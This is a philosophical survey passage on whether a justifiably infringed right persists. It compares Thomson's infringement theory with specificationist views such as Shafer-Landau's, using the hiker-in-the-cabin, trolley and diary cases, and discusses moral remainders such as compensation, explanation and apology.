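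### Whether a specified right can explain a verdict

Thomson thinks that specification has a more basic fault. People often appeal to rights to explain why an act is or is not permissible. Suppose we ask why the hiker may enter, and a moral specificationist answers that the owner has a right only against unjust entry, and that the hiker's entry is not unjust. This amounts to saying that the hiker may enter because he would not be acting unjustly, and Thomson objects that "this circle is too small" to explain why he may.

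She thinks factual specification is also circular, though the circle is larger. Its defenders have to work out when killing is permissible and then tailor the right to fit. If that is the only way to discover what the right is, they can't then explain why a killing is permissible by saying that it does not infringe the right.

Shafer-Landau replies that a specified right explains in the way moral principles usually do. We start with the principle that nobody may enter the cabin without permission except to escape death when there is no other shelter. We add that the hiker will die outside and has no other shelter. It follows that the owner's right does not forbid the hiker from entering. Shafer-Landau thinks we need not have decided about the hiker beforehand, provided that the exceptions are few and describe kinds of circumstances that can recur.

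This argument shows only that the owner's right does not forbid the hiker to enter. Suppose the hiker could dig a companion out of the snow in ten minutes at little risk to himself, but he goes straight inside instead and the companion dies. Going in then was wrong, but it did not wrong the owner. So a specified right can explain why an entry is wrong, but it cannot by itself explain why one is permissible. For that, defenders of specified rights and infringement theorists both have to add that nothing else forbids the entry.

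His reply does answer the charge about the order of inquiry. Someone who learned the principle from blizzards could apply it to an avalanche without first forming an opinion about avalanches. She might revise the principle if the result seemed wrong, but Shafer-Landau fairly observes that moral philosophers of every school do that.

Such exceptions are hard to state because the relevant circumstances vary in degree. Suppose a property right has an exception for people in danger of death. A hiker with a one in two chance of dying may surely break a $300 window, but a hiker whose chance of dying on the way down is one in 100,000 may not, though he too is in some danger. So the exception needs a threshold of danger. That threshold must be higher if the only thing to burn for warmth is a book manuscript the owner has worked on for twenty years, and lower if it is a broken chair. It must also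 depend on how much the fire would improve the hiker's chances, and on whether he ignored a warning that morning.

We can keep the clause short by writing "except when the danger is serious enough in comparison with the damage". This is certainly a repeatable kind of exception, but to apply it we have to weigh the danger against the damage, and the clause gives no method for doing so. We could instead list every combination of danger and damage that justifies entry, without using the words "serious enough". That list would be very long, and it is hard to see how anyone could compile it except by considering the combinations one by one.

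Shafer-Landau anticipates the objection that a short list will not cover every case. If generally described features matter in the same way whenever they occur, he says, there is no reason to deny that the exceptive clauses could consist entirely of them. If they do not, then moral particularism is true and there are no general moral principles. The infringement theory would then fail too, because it relies on broadly described rights. He counts it as a small advantage of specificationism that it could survive if particularism were true.

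But a few features could always matter in the same way and still combine in indefinitely many ways. Danger to life always counts in favour of entering, and damage to the owner's things always counts against it. If these general principles are true, particularism is false. They still do not give us a short list of exceptions, just as knowing that price and quality both matter does not give us a short list of the cars worth buying.

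Thomson acknowledges that infringement theorists face a version of the same objection. If "his right is overridden" means only that it is permissible to infringe it, then saying that the hiker may enter because the owner's right is overridden explains nothing. She says that people who talk this way need an account of what makes one right more stringent than another. The account must not depend on prior verdicts about what is permissible, and in 1976 she had none to offer.

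She later supplied part of one with her account of stringency in *The Realm of Rights*. We can often judge how bad an infringement would be for the claim holder without knowing whether it is permissible. Losing her manuscript is worse for the owner than losing a chair, whatever the weather, which is why the hiker needs a better justification for burning the manuscript.

Specificationists can use this explanation too. Shafer-Landau says that whatever considerations the other side uses to decide when a right gives way, he can use to decide what the right contains. This is correct, so the infringement theory cannot give better verdicts. But if he uses this explanation, the hiker is permitted to act because the hiker's life matters much more than the owner's loss. The exception in her right follows from that comparison and adds nothing to it. His answer about few and repeatable exceptions therefore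 succeeds only where the exceptions are all-or-nothing, such as one that lets people in when the owner has invited them. For emergencies, he can explain as much as Thomson can, but not by appealing to the right.

Shafer-Landau also uses her test against the infringement theory. If rights are sometimes overridden, we cannot infer that an act is wrong from the fact that it infringes a right. We can make that inference from a specified right and a description of the facts. This would be an advantage if deducing a verdict were the same as explaining it, but the two are different. If we had a complete list of permissible entries, we could deduce that the hiker's entry is permissible by finding it on the list, but we still would not know why it is permissible.

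Brink (2023), in *Two Conceptions of Rights*, makes a slightly different charge of circularity, based on how people argue. If picnickers ask the owner why they have to leave, she will say that it is her cabin, and she means this as a reason why they must go. If having a right to the cabin were simply being entitled, all things considered, to have them leave, she would only be repeating that they must go.

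Brink, who thinks there are rights of both kinds, concedes that a right with many built-in exceptions could in principle serve as a premise. If the owner and the picnickers already agreed on the exceptions, she could cite her right and point out that none of the exceptions applied. So his objection does little to weaken Shafer-Landau's view, which allows people to know a specified right before they apply it. Brink is objecting to views like Oberdiek's.

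Oberdiek agrees with the premise of the charge. On his view, one argues towards rights and not from them, and citing a right as a reason for a conclusion about what is permissible would beg the question. So, unlike Shafer-Landau, he doesn't need to show that specified rights explain verdicts. He thinks other considerations explain them, such as the hiker's need and the owner's loss. Thomson herself mentions a similar possibility at the end of her lecture. Perhaps attributing a right to someone is only a way of talking about what is permissible that groups such judgements together and lets us compare whole clusters of cases.

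However, he needs to explain what makes a conclusion about permissibility a right that the owner has. When the hiker leaves his companion in the snow, his entry is wrong, all things considered. If the owner's right were simply a right that nobody enter when entering would be wrong, the hiker would have infringed it, and she could, absurdly, complain about the break-in on the grounds that a stranger was dying outside. "Unjustly" must therefore mean something like "in a way that wrongs her". But then the right is only a right that people not wrong the owner by entering, and we still need an account of when an entry wrongs her rather than somebody else.

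Oberdiek also has to explain why people cite rights so often if doing so always begs the question. His placeholders help explain this. When the owner tells the picnickers that the cabin is hers, she gives them a reason in shorthand, summing up familiar considerations that normally settle such matters. In a blizzard, there are further considerations that the shorthand doesn't cover.

This is a reasonable account of how people talk, but it brings him closer to the infringement theory than he might like. The considerations that the owner sums up still count against burning her furniture once the storm begins, which is why the hiker should burn the old chair before the manuscript. An infringement theorist will say that this is all she meant by a right that persists. The two sides can still disagree about whether the hiker owes it to the owner to respect those considerations, or whether they are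 merely reasons to limit the damage. That question remains open even if rights are conclusions.

### The person on the side track

In Thomson's version of the trolley problem, you are driving a trolley whose brakes have failed. Five workmen are on the track ahead and cannot get off. You can steer onto a side track, where one workman is also unable to get off. Thomson assumes that you may turn, and that the one man has a right to life if the rest of us do. But if a right excludes every case in which someone may justifiably act against it, he has no right that you not run him over. He has done nothing to deserve this and just happens to be working on the side track when five other men are on the main one.

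If a workman has a right to life at noon and the brakes fail a minute later, Shafer-Landau thinks the workman still has the same right, with the same exceptions, and would lose it only by waiving it or forfeiting it through wrongdoing. The brake failure puts him in circumstances that the exceptions cover. Shafer-Landau thinks the objection is tempting mainly because people picture rights appearing and disappearing as circumstances change, which would be odd. He admits that, on his view, we are more often mistaken about which rights people have.

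Another version of Thomson's tank case shows why it helps to keep the right constant. Just as Victim is about to fire, the tank stalls, and Aggressor climbs out, falls and breaks both ankles. Victim can now get away and may no longer kill him. If Aggressor lost his right not to be killed when he attacked, we have to say that he regained it when he fell. If the right contains an exception, we can say instead that he always had a right not to be killed except while he posed that kind of threat, and that he no longer poses it.

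Wellman's version does not have this advantage, because on that version rights do come and go with the circumstances. But someone who accepts it could reply that rights often do so through no fault of their holders. If a friend lets you use her cabin for as long as she lives, you lose that right when she dies, and you gain a better one if she leaves you the cabin in her will. This reply is less convincing for the right not to be killed. Most people think we have that right simply because we are human beings, and the man on the side track is still a human being.

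The idea that all human beings have the same basic rights also leads to a more precise objection. All six men have the same morally relevant natural features, and none of them has waived or forfeited anything. So all six have the same right to life, and therefore the same protection against being killed. If the five are protected, then the one seems to be protected too, which would mean that nobody may be killed even though someone will be killed.

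Shafer-Landau says one could accept this conclusion and hold that the driver faces a moral dilemma, in which everything he can do is wrong. But he thinks specificationists can avoid the conclusion. Suppose you and I both have a right not to be killed unless we credibly threaten to kill someone immediately. I aim a loaded pistol at someone, and you do not. Our rights are identical, but others may now kill me but not you. In the same way, all six workmen can have the same right without it protecting all six, because they are standing in different places.

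The pistol case differs from the trolley case because I chose to draw. Shafer-Landau accepts this difference and says that bad luck can put someone in the circumstances that an exception describes, which is often tragic. He denies that giving up specificationism would make it less tragic, and he is plainly right, because under the infringement theory the driver may still turn the trolley and the man still dies, even though he keeps his right.

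The infringement theory gives the man a different description of what the driver does to him, but it does not obviously give him or his family anything else. Thomson does not suppose that the driver would have to compensate the man's heirs, so she cannot argue for his right as she argues for the right of the man with the freezer. She relies instead on the thought that if we have a right to life, so does he. But specificationists agree that he has the same right as everyone else, and the appeal to equality does not show how broad that right is.

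The trolley problem is harder for specificationists when we compare it with the surgeon case, since the driver may kill one workman to save five but the surgeon may not kill one healthy person to do the same. Thomson admits that this is awkward for her as well. If the man on the side track has a right to life and the driver may still kill him, the healthy person's right to life cannot by itself explain why the surgeon must not operate. A specificationist could say that the right has an exception for people who turn an existing danger away from a larger number, but none for people who create a new danger in order to help. This exception would be repeatable, since it would also apply to floods and falling aircraft. But if she drew the distinction only to fit these two verdicts, she could not use it to explain them. She would need some other reason to think it matters whether the danger already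 exists. Shafer-Landau does not propose an exception clause, and says he is not so foolhardy as to try to formulate one in passing.

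## Positions between the two views

Some philosophers think that each camp is partly right. They agree that the hiker may break into the cabin, but disagree about what right, if any, the owner has against him while he does so. Some say she has a lesser kind of right, or a right that is outweighed. Others say the answer depends on why the hiker is permitted to break in.

### A right that the storm defeats

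Montague (2015), in *Specification and Moral Rights*, argues that specified principles have no useful role in inferences about what rights particular people have. Suppose the owner finds picnickers in her kitchen and wants to work out whether she has a right that they leave. If her right contains its own exceptions, she first has to check that none of them is sheltering from a storm, having a heart attack or in some other situation that an exception covers. By then she has done most of the moral thinking herself. Montague also argues that specificationism defeats itself, and he means his objections to apply to every form of it.

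On Montague's own view, the cabin owner's right is only prima facie, and so is everyone else's duty to keep out. In the blizzard, the hiker's need defeats both, so the owner has no full right against him and he has no full duty to stay out, which resolves the puzzle.

The view also offers an explanation of the moral remainder. Shafer-Landau reports that Montague uses Thomson's case of the steak in the stranger's freezer. If the stranger's right has an exception for starving bystanders, the taker has not infringed it, and Montague sees no basis for regret, explanation, apology or compensation. If the stranger instead has a prima facie right to the steak, the taker has acted against that right, which is why taking the steak was permissible but still left a moral remainder.

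Shafer-Landau replies that specificationists can explain the loss in the same way. To decide what the stranger's right covers, they must weigh his interest in keeping his food against the child's life. His interest is outweighed but remains, and it can explain the taker's regret just as well as a prima facie right can.

The considerations behind a right convincingly explain regret, but they explain compensation less well. If the hiker buys the last loaf in the village shop, the next customer's interest in having bread is some reason for him not to buy it, but he owes her no compensation. Specificationists therefore have to explain why the considerations behind a property right do call for compensation. Montague has the same problem, since he has to explain why the cabin owner has a prima facie right and the customer does not.

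Shafer-Landau also presents the prima facie view with a dilemma. If rights are meant to explain verdicts, a prima facie right explains little until we know whether anything defeats it, and he thinks nobody has a plausible method for finding out. A fixed ranking of rights could not reflect that the same consideration matters more in some settings than in others, and it would not tell us what to do when several lower-ranked rights conflict with a higher one. If we simply chose whatever did the most good, rights would no longer have any independent importance. If rights instead only record verdicts, a prima facie right is just a reason for giving somebody a right, and we need not call it a right at all.

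His objection that the method is missing also applies to specificationists, who need one to write their exceptions. The other half of the dilemma is the stronger objection. On Montague's view, the owner has something less than a full right during the storm. If it is only an interest of hers, specificationists recognise it too. If it is something the hiker owes her in particular, Montague's view seems to be Kiesewetter's in different words.

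"Prima facie" could also describe obligation itself, as Bruno suggests in response to a problem about ignorance. Suppose a letting agency sends a walker to the wrong cabin with a key that happens to fit. Perspectivists think that what he ought to do depends on his evidence, which supports going in. But the owner seems to have a right that he stay out, whatever he believes. Bruno suggests that perspectivists give up the principle that ties obligations to reasons, so that the walker could have an obligation to stay out without a corresponding reason to do so.

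An infringement theorist might borrow this idea for the blizzard case. The owner would keep a full right and the hiker a full obligation, but it would not follow that the hiker ought to leave the furniture alone. A difficulty is that he does seem to have a reason to leave it alone, which is why he should burn no more of it than he needs.

### Exceptions inside and outside the right

Infringement theorists also need some exceptions, as Feinberg did for attackers. But if a right may have some exceptions and not others, we need a way to tell which ones it has.

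Liberto proposes the Restricted Account, on which an exception belongs inside a right if and only if it has the same justification that rights have in the broader ethical theory. Any other justified exception stays outside the right, so a person who acts on it infringes a right that still stands.

We cannot apply the test until we know what justifies rights. Suppose rights protect interests so important to an individual that small benefits to other people, however many, do not count against them in deciding what rights there are. An exception to the owner's right for someone who will otherwise die outside rests on the hiker's right to life. That right protects an important interest of his, just as the owner's right protects one of hers. Because the justification is the same, the exception is part of the owner's right. She therefore has no right that the hiker keep out, and he does not infringe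 her right by entering.

Suppose next that nobody is in danger, but the county wants to flood the valley for a reservoir. The reservoir would cover the cabin, worth $50,000, and save 200,000 households $10 each. The total saving is $2 million, forty times the owner's loss. Let us assume that this is enough to justify the flooding. On our theory, rights are justified by the important interests of individuals, not by total benefit, and no single household has an important interest in $10. So this exception is not part of the owner's right. She has a right that the county not flood her cabin, and the county justifiably infringes it.

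The test makes rights less of a patchwork than they are for many specificationists, who have to build every justified exception into the right, whatever its source. Someone who understood why we have rights could predict many of the exceptions Liberto would include. Liberto could also say that the county overrode a right, which a full specificationist cannot.

But the verdicts depend on the ethical theory we start with. Suppose rights exist because recognising them produces the greatest total benefit. Then the county's exception has the same justification as rights do, and it moves inside the right. So does the hiker's exception, if letting people save their lives in this way is also best overall. Anyone who justified every exception by its total benefit would have to put them all inside, and the Restricted Account would become full specificationism. Liberto notes that the account is compatible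 with many theories of what rights are for. But people who hold different theories can apply its test to the same reservoir and disagree about whether the owner's right persists.

The result of the test also depends on how broadly we describe the justification for rights. If we say that rights protect what matters to people, even saving $10 qualifies. If we say that property rights let people make plans and that the right to life protects survival, the owner's right and the hiker's have different justifications. Because the test refers to the justification for rights in general, the description must cover both rights without also covering a $10 saving on water.

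The hiker's right to life may not support the exception if Thomson is right that nobody has a claim to be saved. His claim not to be killed does not support it either, because a locked door does not kill him. We could still put the exception inside the owner's right by appealing directly to the hiker's interest in surviving, since we assumed that important interests justify rights. But someone who thinks that rights protect only people's control over their own bodies and belongings may have to leave the exception outside that right.

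If moral remainders come from infringed rights, the test also implies that the county owes the owner something for her cabin but the hiker owes her nothing for her furniture. Most people think both should pay. Someone who accepts the test must explain the hiker's debt without appealing to an infringed right, and the same explanation may also cover the county's debt.

### Rights that fit together

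Although Liberto leaves some justified exceptions outside the right, other philosophers doubt that total benefit can ever justify such an exception. They think both main camps wrongly assume that we settle conflicts by weighing. Infringement theorists and defenders of the prima facie view weigh the owner's right against the hiker's need, while Shafer-Landau, Wellman and Oberdiek do their weighing earlier, to find out what the right is.

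Holistic specification is a form of specificationism without this weighing. On this view, no amount of good can outweigh a right, and only other people's rights can limit what it covers. We work out what the owner's right to the cabin is by asking which rights everybody could have together, rather than by starting with a broad right and subtracting from it whenever something weightier comes along.

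Rights of way on the road work a little like this. When two drivers meet at a junction, the rules give each a right that ends where the other's begins, so the driver who has to wait has not lost anything that was his. We do not suppose that each has a general right to drive on and that one right outweighs the other.

In the blizzard case, a defender of this view would say that the owner has no right against the hiker, because a system that gives everyone a right to life cannot also give anyone a property right broad enough to include keeping a dying person out of the only shelter. This argument does not depend on the hiker's life being worth more than $1,000.

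The same system might explain why he has to pay. His right to life limits her right to exclude him, but only as far as he needs to survive. He needed to burn the furniture, but he does not need her to bear the cost in spring. So she could have a claim to the furniture's value even though she had no claim that he leave it unburned. On this account, the duty to pay is part of their rights, and we don't need an overridden right to explain it.

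Holistic specification also has a better answer than most views to the objection that specified rights explain nothing. Its defenders derive the exception to the owner's right from another right, rather than first deciding that the hiker may enter and then adjusting the owner's right to fit.

In the reservoir case, this view implies that the county may not flood the owner's cabin without her consent. No household has a right to save $10, so the savings cannot limit her right, even if there were 200 million households. People who dislike compulsory purchase may welcome that result, but the same reasoning applies when the stakes are much higher. If other people's rights require no exception to an innocent person's right not to be tortured, nobody may torture him, however many lives it would save.

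The view also probably involves some weighing. The hiker's right to life limits the owner's property right, but one might ask why her property right does not limit his right to life. The obvious answer is that survival matters more than furniture, but the view rejects comparisons of that kind. A defender could say instead that people have to be alive to own anything, so a system of property cannot leave them to die in order to protect property.

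That answer has some force when the hiker will certainly die outside, but not when his danger is a matter of degree. One system might let people break a stranger's window to escape a one per cent chance of death, while another might require a ten per cent chance. In either system, everybody could have the same rights, and those rights would not conflict. So we cannot tell which system is correct from the requirement that rights fit together. To choose between them, we seem to need to know how much a window matters compared with a given risk of death.

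### Rules that lose without disappearing

Infringement theorists accept that weighing is necessary, but it can seem contradictory to say that the hiker both has a duty to keep out and may go in. Some philosophers respond to this apparent contradiction with default logic, which models reasoning with rules that have exceptions.

Gomez (2024), in *The Defeasibility of Rights*, explains the idea with birds. In classical logic, "birds fly" would mean "if something is a bird, then it flies", and a single penguin would make that false. In default logic, "birds fly" is a default rule, so we conclude that a bird flies unless we learn something that defeats the conclusion. When we learn that the bird is a penguin, we withdraw the conclusion but keep the rule for other birds.

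We can put the cabin in the same form with two default rules:

- Rule A: if a building belongs to someone else, keep out.
- Rule B: if you will die without the shelter of a building, you may enter it.

We also say that B takes priority over A. In July only A applies to the picnickers, so we conclude that they must leave. In the blizzard both rules apply to the hiker and support opposite conclusions. Since B has priority, we conclude that he may enter, and we do not conclude that he must keep out. We thus avoid a contradiction without deleting A or writing an exception into it.

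A waiver works differently. Suppose the owner has left a key under the mat and a note inviting travellers in. We can add a rule that an invitation makes A inapplicable to the people it covers. A then has no force against them, so no other rule needs to defeat it. We can therefore distinguish a defeated right from a waived one in the logic, although a visitor may go in either way.

Gomez thinks of a right as a collection of such default rules, which people can modify as new cases arise. On this view, the owner does have a right against the hiker. He overrides it, but it is still "in force" in some sense, which is supposed to explain why he owes her compensation. The model also fits how US lawyers argue about free speech. They presume that the right protects political speech, and anyone who wants to restrict such speech has to justify doing so, so nobody has to go through a list of exceptions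 first.

The model also has a more unusual purpose, which is to limit the number of rights. People now claim rights to paid holidays and to the removal of old information about them from the internet. If everything that follows from a right is another right, the list has no obvious end. Gomez therefore separates a right from the conclusions it supports. The owner's property right can justify the conclusion that these picnickers must leave on Saturday afternoon without giving her a further right that they leave then. Shafer-Landau's fallback position, by contrast, replaced the owner's general right with a very large number of particular ones.

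To make this separation, Gomez gives up the doctrine that rights and duties always correspond. This is a considerable drawback in the debate about the cabin, which started from the idea that the owner has a claim-right only if other people owe her a matching duty. Without that idea, it is harder to explain what it means for her right to be in force against the hiker.

The explanation of compensation faces a more serious problem. The rule that birds fly remains in force despite the exception for penguins, but nobody has to make up for a penguin's failure to fly. So a rule can remain in force without leaving a remainder, and we need to know what is different about the owner's rule. We could add a third rule requiring people to pay for whatever they destroy under Rule B. But a specificationist could add the same rule, and it would not show that the hiker had acted against a right.

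A specificationist could accept the whole model. She would use the word "right" only for conclusions that remain after the priorities are applied, and would treat Rule A as a reason to think the owner has a right. In the blizzard that reason is overridden, so she would conclude that the owner has no right. The rules, priorities and verdicts would be the same. Default logic therefore shows that the infringement theory is consistent, but not that it is true.

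### Two kinds of right

Brink thinks the word "right" has two legitimate uses, so we need not choose whether the rules or the conclusions that survive weighing are the real rights. A contributory right is an important consideration that usually settles what people may do, but other considerations can defeat it. A resultant right is what somebody is entitled to once we have weighed everything, so nothing can defeat it.

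His own version of the cabin involves two people hunting in a remote area. One of them accidentally shoots himself, and the other goes into an empty cabin, without permission, to telephone for help. According to Brink, the owner has a contributory right against this entry but no resultant right against it. The two hunters still owe her an explanation and an apology, as well as compensation if they damaged anything, and they owe these because of the breach of her contributory right. Feinberg's hiker is in the same position. (Brink would drop Thomson's distinction and say that people may sometimes permissibly "violate" a contributory right, but little depends on the word.)

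He finds both kinds of right in ordinary thinking. John Stuart Mill held that to have a right is to have a claim that society ought to protect, which makes the right a conclusion about what society ought to do. Judges also look for resultant rights when they ask which of two litigants is entitled to win. But people also speak of rights that conflict, as when a fair trial requires a witness to reveal private information. The defendant's right and the witness's right cannot both be resultant, since one has to give way.

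Another example comes from American constitutional law, where courts generally uphold a law that restricts a fundamental right only if it pursues a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Brink cites a study of federal cases in which courts upheld 30 per cent of the laws they tested this way. It is natural to say that the upheld laws justifiably restricted a right, but someone who recognises only resultant rights has to say that there was no right to what those laws restricted.

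Contributory rights, such as freedom of association or privacy, are also easier to state, and Brink calls them "large print" rights. Resultant rights need fine print, because each way a large-print right can be defeated becomes another qualification. He therefore expects people to use the large-print rights in their arguments and to discover the fine print only when they have finished arguing.

This distinction seems at first to resolve the dispute about the cabin, because she keeps one kind of right, as infringement theorists claim, and lacks the other, as specificationists claim.

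However, specificationists need not accept that contributory rights are rights. Brink considers a philosopher who calls them only sources of rights, much as some legal theorists have said that statutes are only sources of law and that the law itself is whatever the courts finally decide. Brink thinks this position is coherent but revises ordinary language for no good reason. He may be right about the language, but even if we call contributory rights "rights", the specificationist could still hold that the hiker did everything he owed the owner.

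Suppose one of the chairs in the cabin is a beautifully crafted antique. Its beauty, the owner's property right and the hopes of the friend who was going to borrow the cabin in spring all count against burning it, but the hiker's need for warmth outweighs them. Nobody thinks he owes money to the friend or to admirers of old furniture. If he owes the owner compensation because he breached a duty to her, the infringement theorists were right about more than terminology. If he owes it because people should generally pay for what they use up in saving themselves, her contributory right may have been no more than a reason to spare the chair.

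So Brink shifts the dispute to which kind of right leaves remainders. He says that contributory rights do, and he sees no satisfactory explanation of remainders for someone who recognises only resultant rights. But he also says that only some permissible breaches of contributory rights call for repair. If the attacker in the tank had a contributory right to life, breaching it left nothing owed to his heirs, at least on Feinberg's view, so something other than a contributory right must distinguish him from the cabin's owner.

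Unlike the owner, the attacker brought the harm on himself. A specificationist can appeal to this difference too, by saying that the hiker must pay because he saved himself at the expense of someone who had no part in his trouble. Brink can reply that the owner's innocence matters only because the hiker took something that was hers, since the customer who found no bread in the shop was also innocent. But a specificationist agrees that the furniture was hers. The two sides still disagree about whether owning it gave her a claim against the hiker while he was burning it, or only a claim to be paid afterwards.

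## What is owed besides money after a justified loss

People owe money for many reasons, so a debt is an awkward test of whether a right persists, and it helps to start with a case in which there is nothing to pay for. In an example from Bruno's *Perspectivism and Rights* (2025), Sam urgently needs to know a blood group to save Riya's life, and it may be in Rayan's diary. Rayan hasn't agreed to let him read it, but almost everyone thinks he may read it anyway. Bruno thinks that when Rayan comes back that afternoon and finds that Sam has been through her diary, he owes her a lengthy explanation and perhaps even an apology.

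The state can cause a similar loss. In *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights*, Schauer (2022) imagines a speaker who has done nothing wrong but has enraged a hostile audience. If the police cannot control the audience and mass violence is imminent, they may stop him from speaking. He may have lost no money, but he has lost the chance to exercise a right. Schauer suggests that even an apology or a sincere expression of regret might count as redress.

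Infringement theorists can argue from such cases as follows:

1. After a justified loss, the person who caused it owes something to the person who suffered it.
2. Only a right of hers that persisted while he acted explains why he owes it to her.
3. So her right persisted.

If Rayan asked why her diary had been moved and Sam told her to mind her own business, that would be worse than rude. This counts against a specificationist, who could say that Sam owes Rayan nothing and that explaining himself would merely be good manners. Da Silva attributes to the philosophers W. D. Ross and Robert Nozick the view that a justified breach of duty can leave "traces" of wrongfulness. These traces call for a response, such as compunction or compensation, and it can be wrong not to give one.

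The second premise is more doubtful because it rules out every other explanation. It may also be true of some remainders and false of others, so we need to consider regret, explanation and apology separately.

### Three kinds of regret

In 1976 the British philosopher Bernard Williams described agent-regret, the regret people feel about what they themselves have done. Suppose a driver kills a dog that ran into the road, and she could not have stopped. She and her passenger both regret that the dog died, but she also regrets that she killed it, and we would think it strange if she felt only what her passenger felt.

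People with agent-regret often wish that they had acted differently, but as Kiesewetter points out, Williams did not think that agent-regret requires this wish. Someone who faces a conflict can believe that he acted for the best and still have agent-regret, wishing only that things had been otherwise. The hiker in the cabin has no reason to wish that he had acted differently, since he would have died, but he can wish that the storm had missed the mountain.

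Agent-regret gives little support to the argument, because it can be fitting even when nobody had a right. Suppose the hiker had kept himself alive by burning a violin his grandfather had left him. He would regret burning it in a way no bystander could, but he would not have infringed anybody's right.

Kiesewetter describes a narrower kind of regret, which is regret at not having done what one owed to someone. This regret would make no sense if the hiker had burned only his own violin. If he ought to feel it about burning the furniture, then the owner must have had a right that he leave the furniture alone.

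However, we can't tell that this is the regret he ought to feel unless we already know that he owed it to her to leave her things alone. A specificationist can describe another regret that is just as personal and also concerns her. The hiker can regret that he used up her things without her permission, which is true whether or not he had a duty to leave them alone during the storm. Few people in his position could tell which of these regrets they felt. So it is hard to use regret as evidence for a persisting right, even if it is fitting for the hiker to have a regret that nobody else could have. Kiesewetter's wider argument, from the structure of the reasons that go with rights, does not depend on this evidence.

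### Asking first and explaining afterwards

Thomson thinks that someone who will have to infringe a claim ought to seek a release first if he can. It is less clear why he should ask if he may go ahead whatever the answer. Danny Frederick unintentionally gives a sharp example of this difficulty in *Permissible Right-Infringement, Part 3* (2013). He supposes that the owner is inside the cabin when the hiker arrives, and that she tells him to go away because it is private property.

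Frederick thinks the hiker may force his way in and that the owner therefore may not keep him out. Two library members may each be permitted to borrow the only copy of a book, but they can't both be permitted to have it at the same time. Likewise, the hiker can't be permitted to enter while the owner is permitted to exclude him. Her refusal is therefore wrong, and it doesn't affect whether he may go in.

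Her consent would still make a difference to what he owes her. If she lets him in, he enters as a guest and has nothing to make up for unless he damages something. If she refuses and he breaks in, he owes her amends for infringing her right, according to Frederick, and she owes him an apology for turning him away. He may not withhold his own apology on the grounds that she has not offered hers, which Frederick thinks would be a kind of revenge. An infringement theorist can say that her consent makes this difference because she still has a right that she can waive.

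Specificationists can explain the duty to ask in another way. The hiker may be wrong about whether he needs the cabin or what he needs to burn. The owner may know of an unlocked hut fifty metres away, or a pile of logs under the porch. If her right has an exception only for people who really need her cabin, he should do what he can to find out whether he is one of them.

This explains why the hiker should ask somebody who knows the cabin, but not why he should ask the owner. Suppose a caretaker knows it much better than she does, and the hiker can telephone both of them. He should surely still call the owner, even if the caretaker tells him everything he needs to know. If he called only the caretaker, he would be treating the owner as just a source of information about the cabin, when it belongs to her.

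So specificationists need to add that people who rely on an exception to someone's right should answer to her for doing so, in advance if there is time. This seems natural for them to say. Suppose your right to your diary has an exception for emergencies, and I read it and claim there was an emergency. You have an interest in knowing whether my claim is true, because if it isn't, I have violated your right. I am also the person best placed to tell you.

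The same idea explains why Sam should give an explanation to Rayan and not to her mother, who may be just as upset that somebody has read the diary. When Rayan finds the diary out of place, she has good evidence that someone has violated her right, whereas her mother has no such right. Sam owes Rayan an explanation because she has a right that he might have violated, which does not imply that he infringed it.

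People can also owe explanations for acts that no one had a right against. Someone who leaves a partner of twenty years owes the partner an explanation, though the partner had no right that he stay. If an infringement theorist replies that the partner has a separate right to an explanation, specificationists can say that Rayan has one too.

### Whether the considerations that lost can explain the remainder

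Shafer-Landau's reply to Montague, that the losing considerations still count, also applies to the diary. Rayan's interest in privacy can still explain why there was something morally bad about Sam's reading it, even though that interest did not give her a right that Sam leave the diary closed while Riya was dying.

This explains why something of value was lost, but not why Sam owes anything to Rayan in particular. Her mother's distress also counted against reading the diary, and it was also outweighed. Sam may be sorry that the mother is upset, but he doesn't owe her an explanation. If every outweighed consideration left something owing, he would owe an explanation to everyone his decision upset.

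Shafer-Landau could say that only some of these considerations leave a debt, namely those that would ordinarily have given someone a right. Rayan's interest in keeping her diary private ordinarily gives her a right that other people not read it, whereas her mother's distress ordinarily gives her mother no such right. This correctly implies that Sam owes Rayan and not her mother, but it doesn't settle how Rayan's interest counted while Riya was in danger. If it gave Sam a duty to Rayan that his duty to save Riya outweighed, then Rayan had what infringement theorists call a right. If it gave him no duty to her, then it counted against the act just as her mother's distress did, and it is unclear why it should leave a debt when the distress does not.

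The best way out of this difficulty is to go back to the idea that Sam has to answer to Rayan because he relied on an exception to her right. But then he owes the explanation to her because of that duty, not because her interest was outweighed.

Oberdiek made a different proposal in 2004 while criticizing Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating one. As Bruno presents it, the proposal starts from the fact that there are many different values. The hiker has to choose between his life and someone's property, and Sam between Riya's health and Rayan's privacy. Even if they choose perfectly, they can't avoid damaging something valuable. Oberdiek thinks this can explain the moral remainder even though both did everything they were obliged to do.

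Botterell's *In Defence of Infringement* (2008) defends Thomson. Bruno cites Botterell for a much fuller statement of the objection that specificationists cannot account for remainders. Oberdiek published a reply in which he maintained his position.

Bruno's own objection to Oberdiek is that people often have to choose between values without owing anyone anything afterwards. Suppose a woman on a moderate income has decided to give half of it to charity, and must choose between health care in poor countries, the fight against climate change, and help for victims of war and persecution. Whichever she chooses, she will leave something valuable undone, and she may well regret it. But she does not owe the other charities an explanation, let alone compensation. According to Bruno, Sam's case is different because Rayan had a right that Sam not read her diary, whereas no charity had a right to the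 donation.

Oberdiek might answer that the donor only fails to help, while the hiker and Sam both damage something. That difference matters in many parts of ethics, but it does not seem to be what matters here, because people can do damage without owing anyone an explanation. Suppose a baker opens a shop opposite a bakery that one family has run for a century, and puts it out of business by selling better bread. He has destroyed something valuable and may be sorry about it, but he doesn't owe the family an explanation or an apology.

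So value pluralism does not explain why some cases leave a debt and others only regret. Bruno seems right that the difference has something to do with rights. But this supports the infringement theory only if a debt requires the agent to have infringed the right. Specificationists also think that Rayan has a right concerning her diary and that the family has no right to its customers, so they can appeal to the same difference.

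Someone who infringes a right does not always owe something afterwards, either. On the infringement theory, a man who elbows you aside to reach a choking child infringes your right not to be elbowed, but you would hardly expect him to come back and explain. Da Silva complains that we largely lack criteria for when a justified breach leaves traces, and proposes three necessary conditions. Infringement theorists need such criteria as much as specificationists do.

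### Rights that give no reason

Bruno thinks that an infringement can leave something owing even if the infringer had no reason to act otherwise. In another version of the diary case, Riya impersonates her twin Rayan and tells Sam that he may read the diary. Sam has no way of telling that he is talking to the wrong twin. As a perspectivist, Bruno believes that what people ought to do depends on the evidence available to them, and Sam has no evidence that Rayan objects. On this view, Rayan's privacy gives Sam no reason to leave the diary alone.

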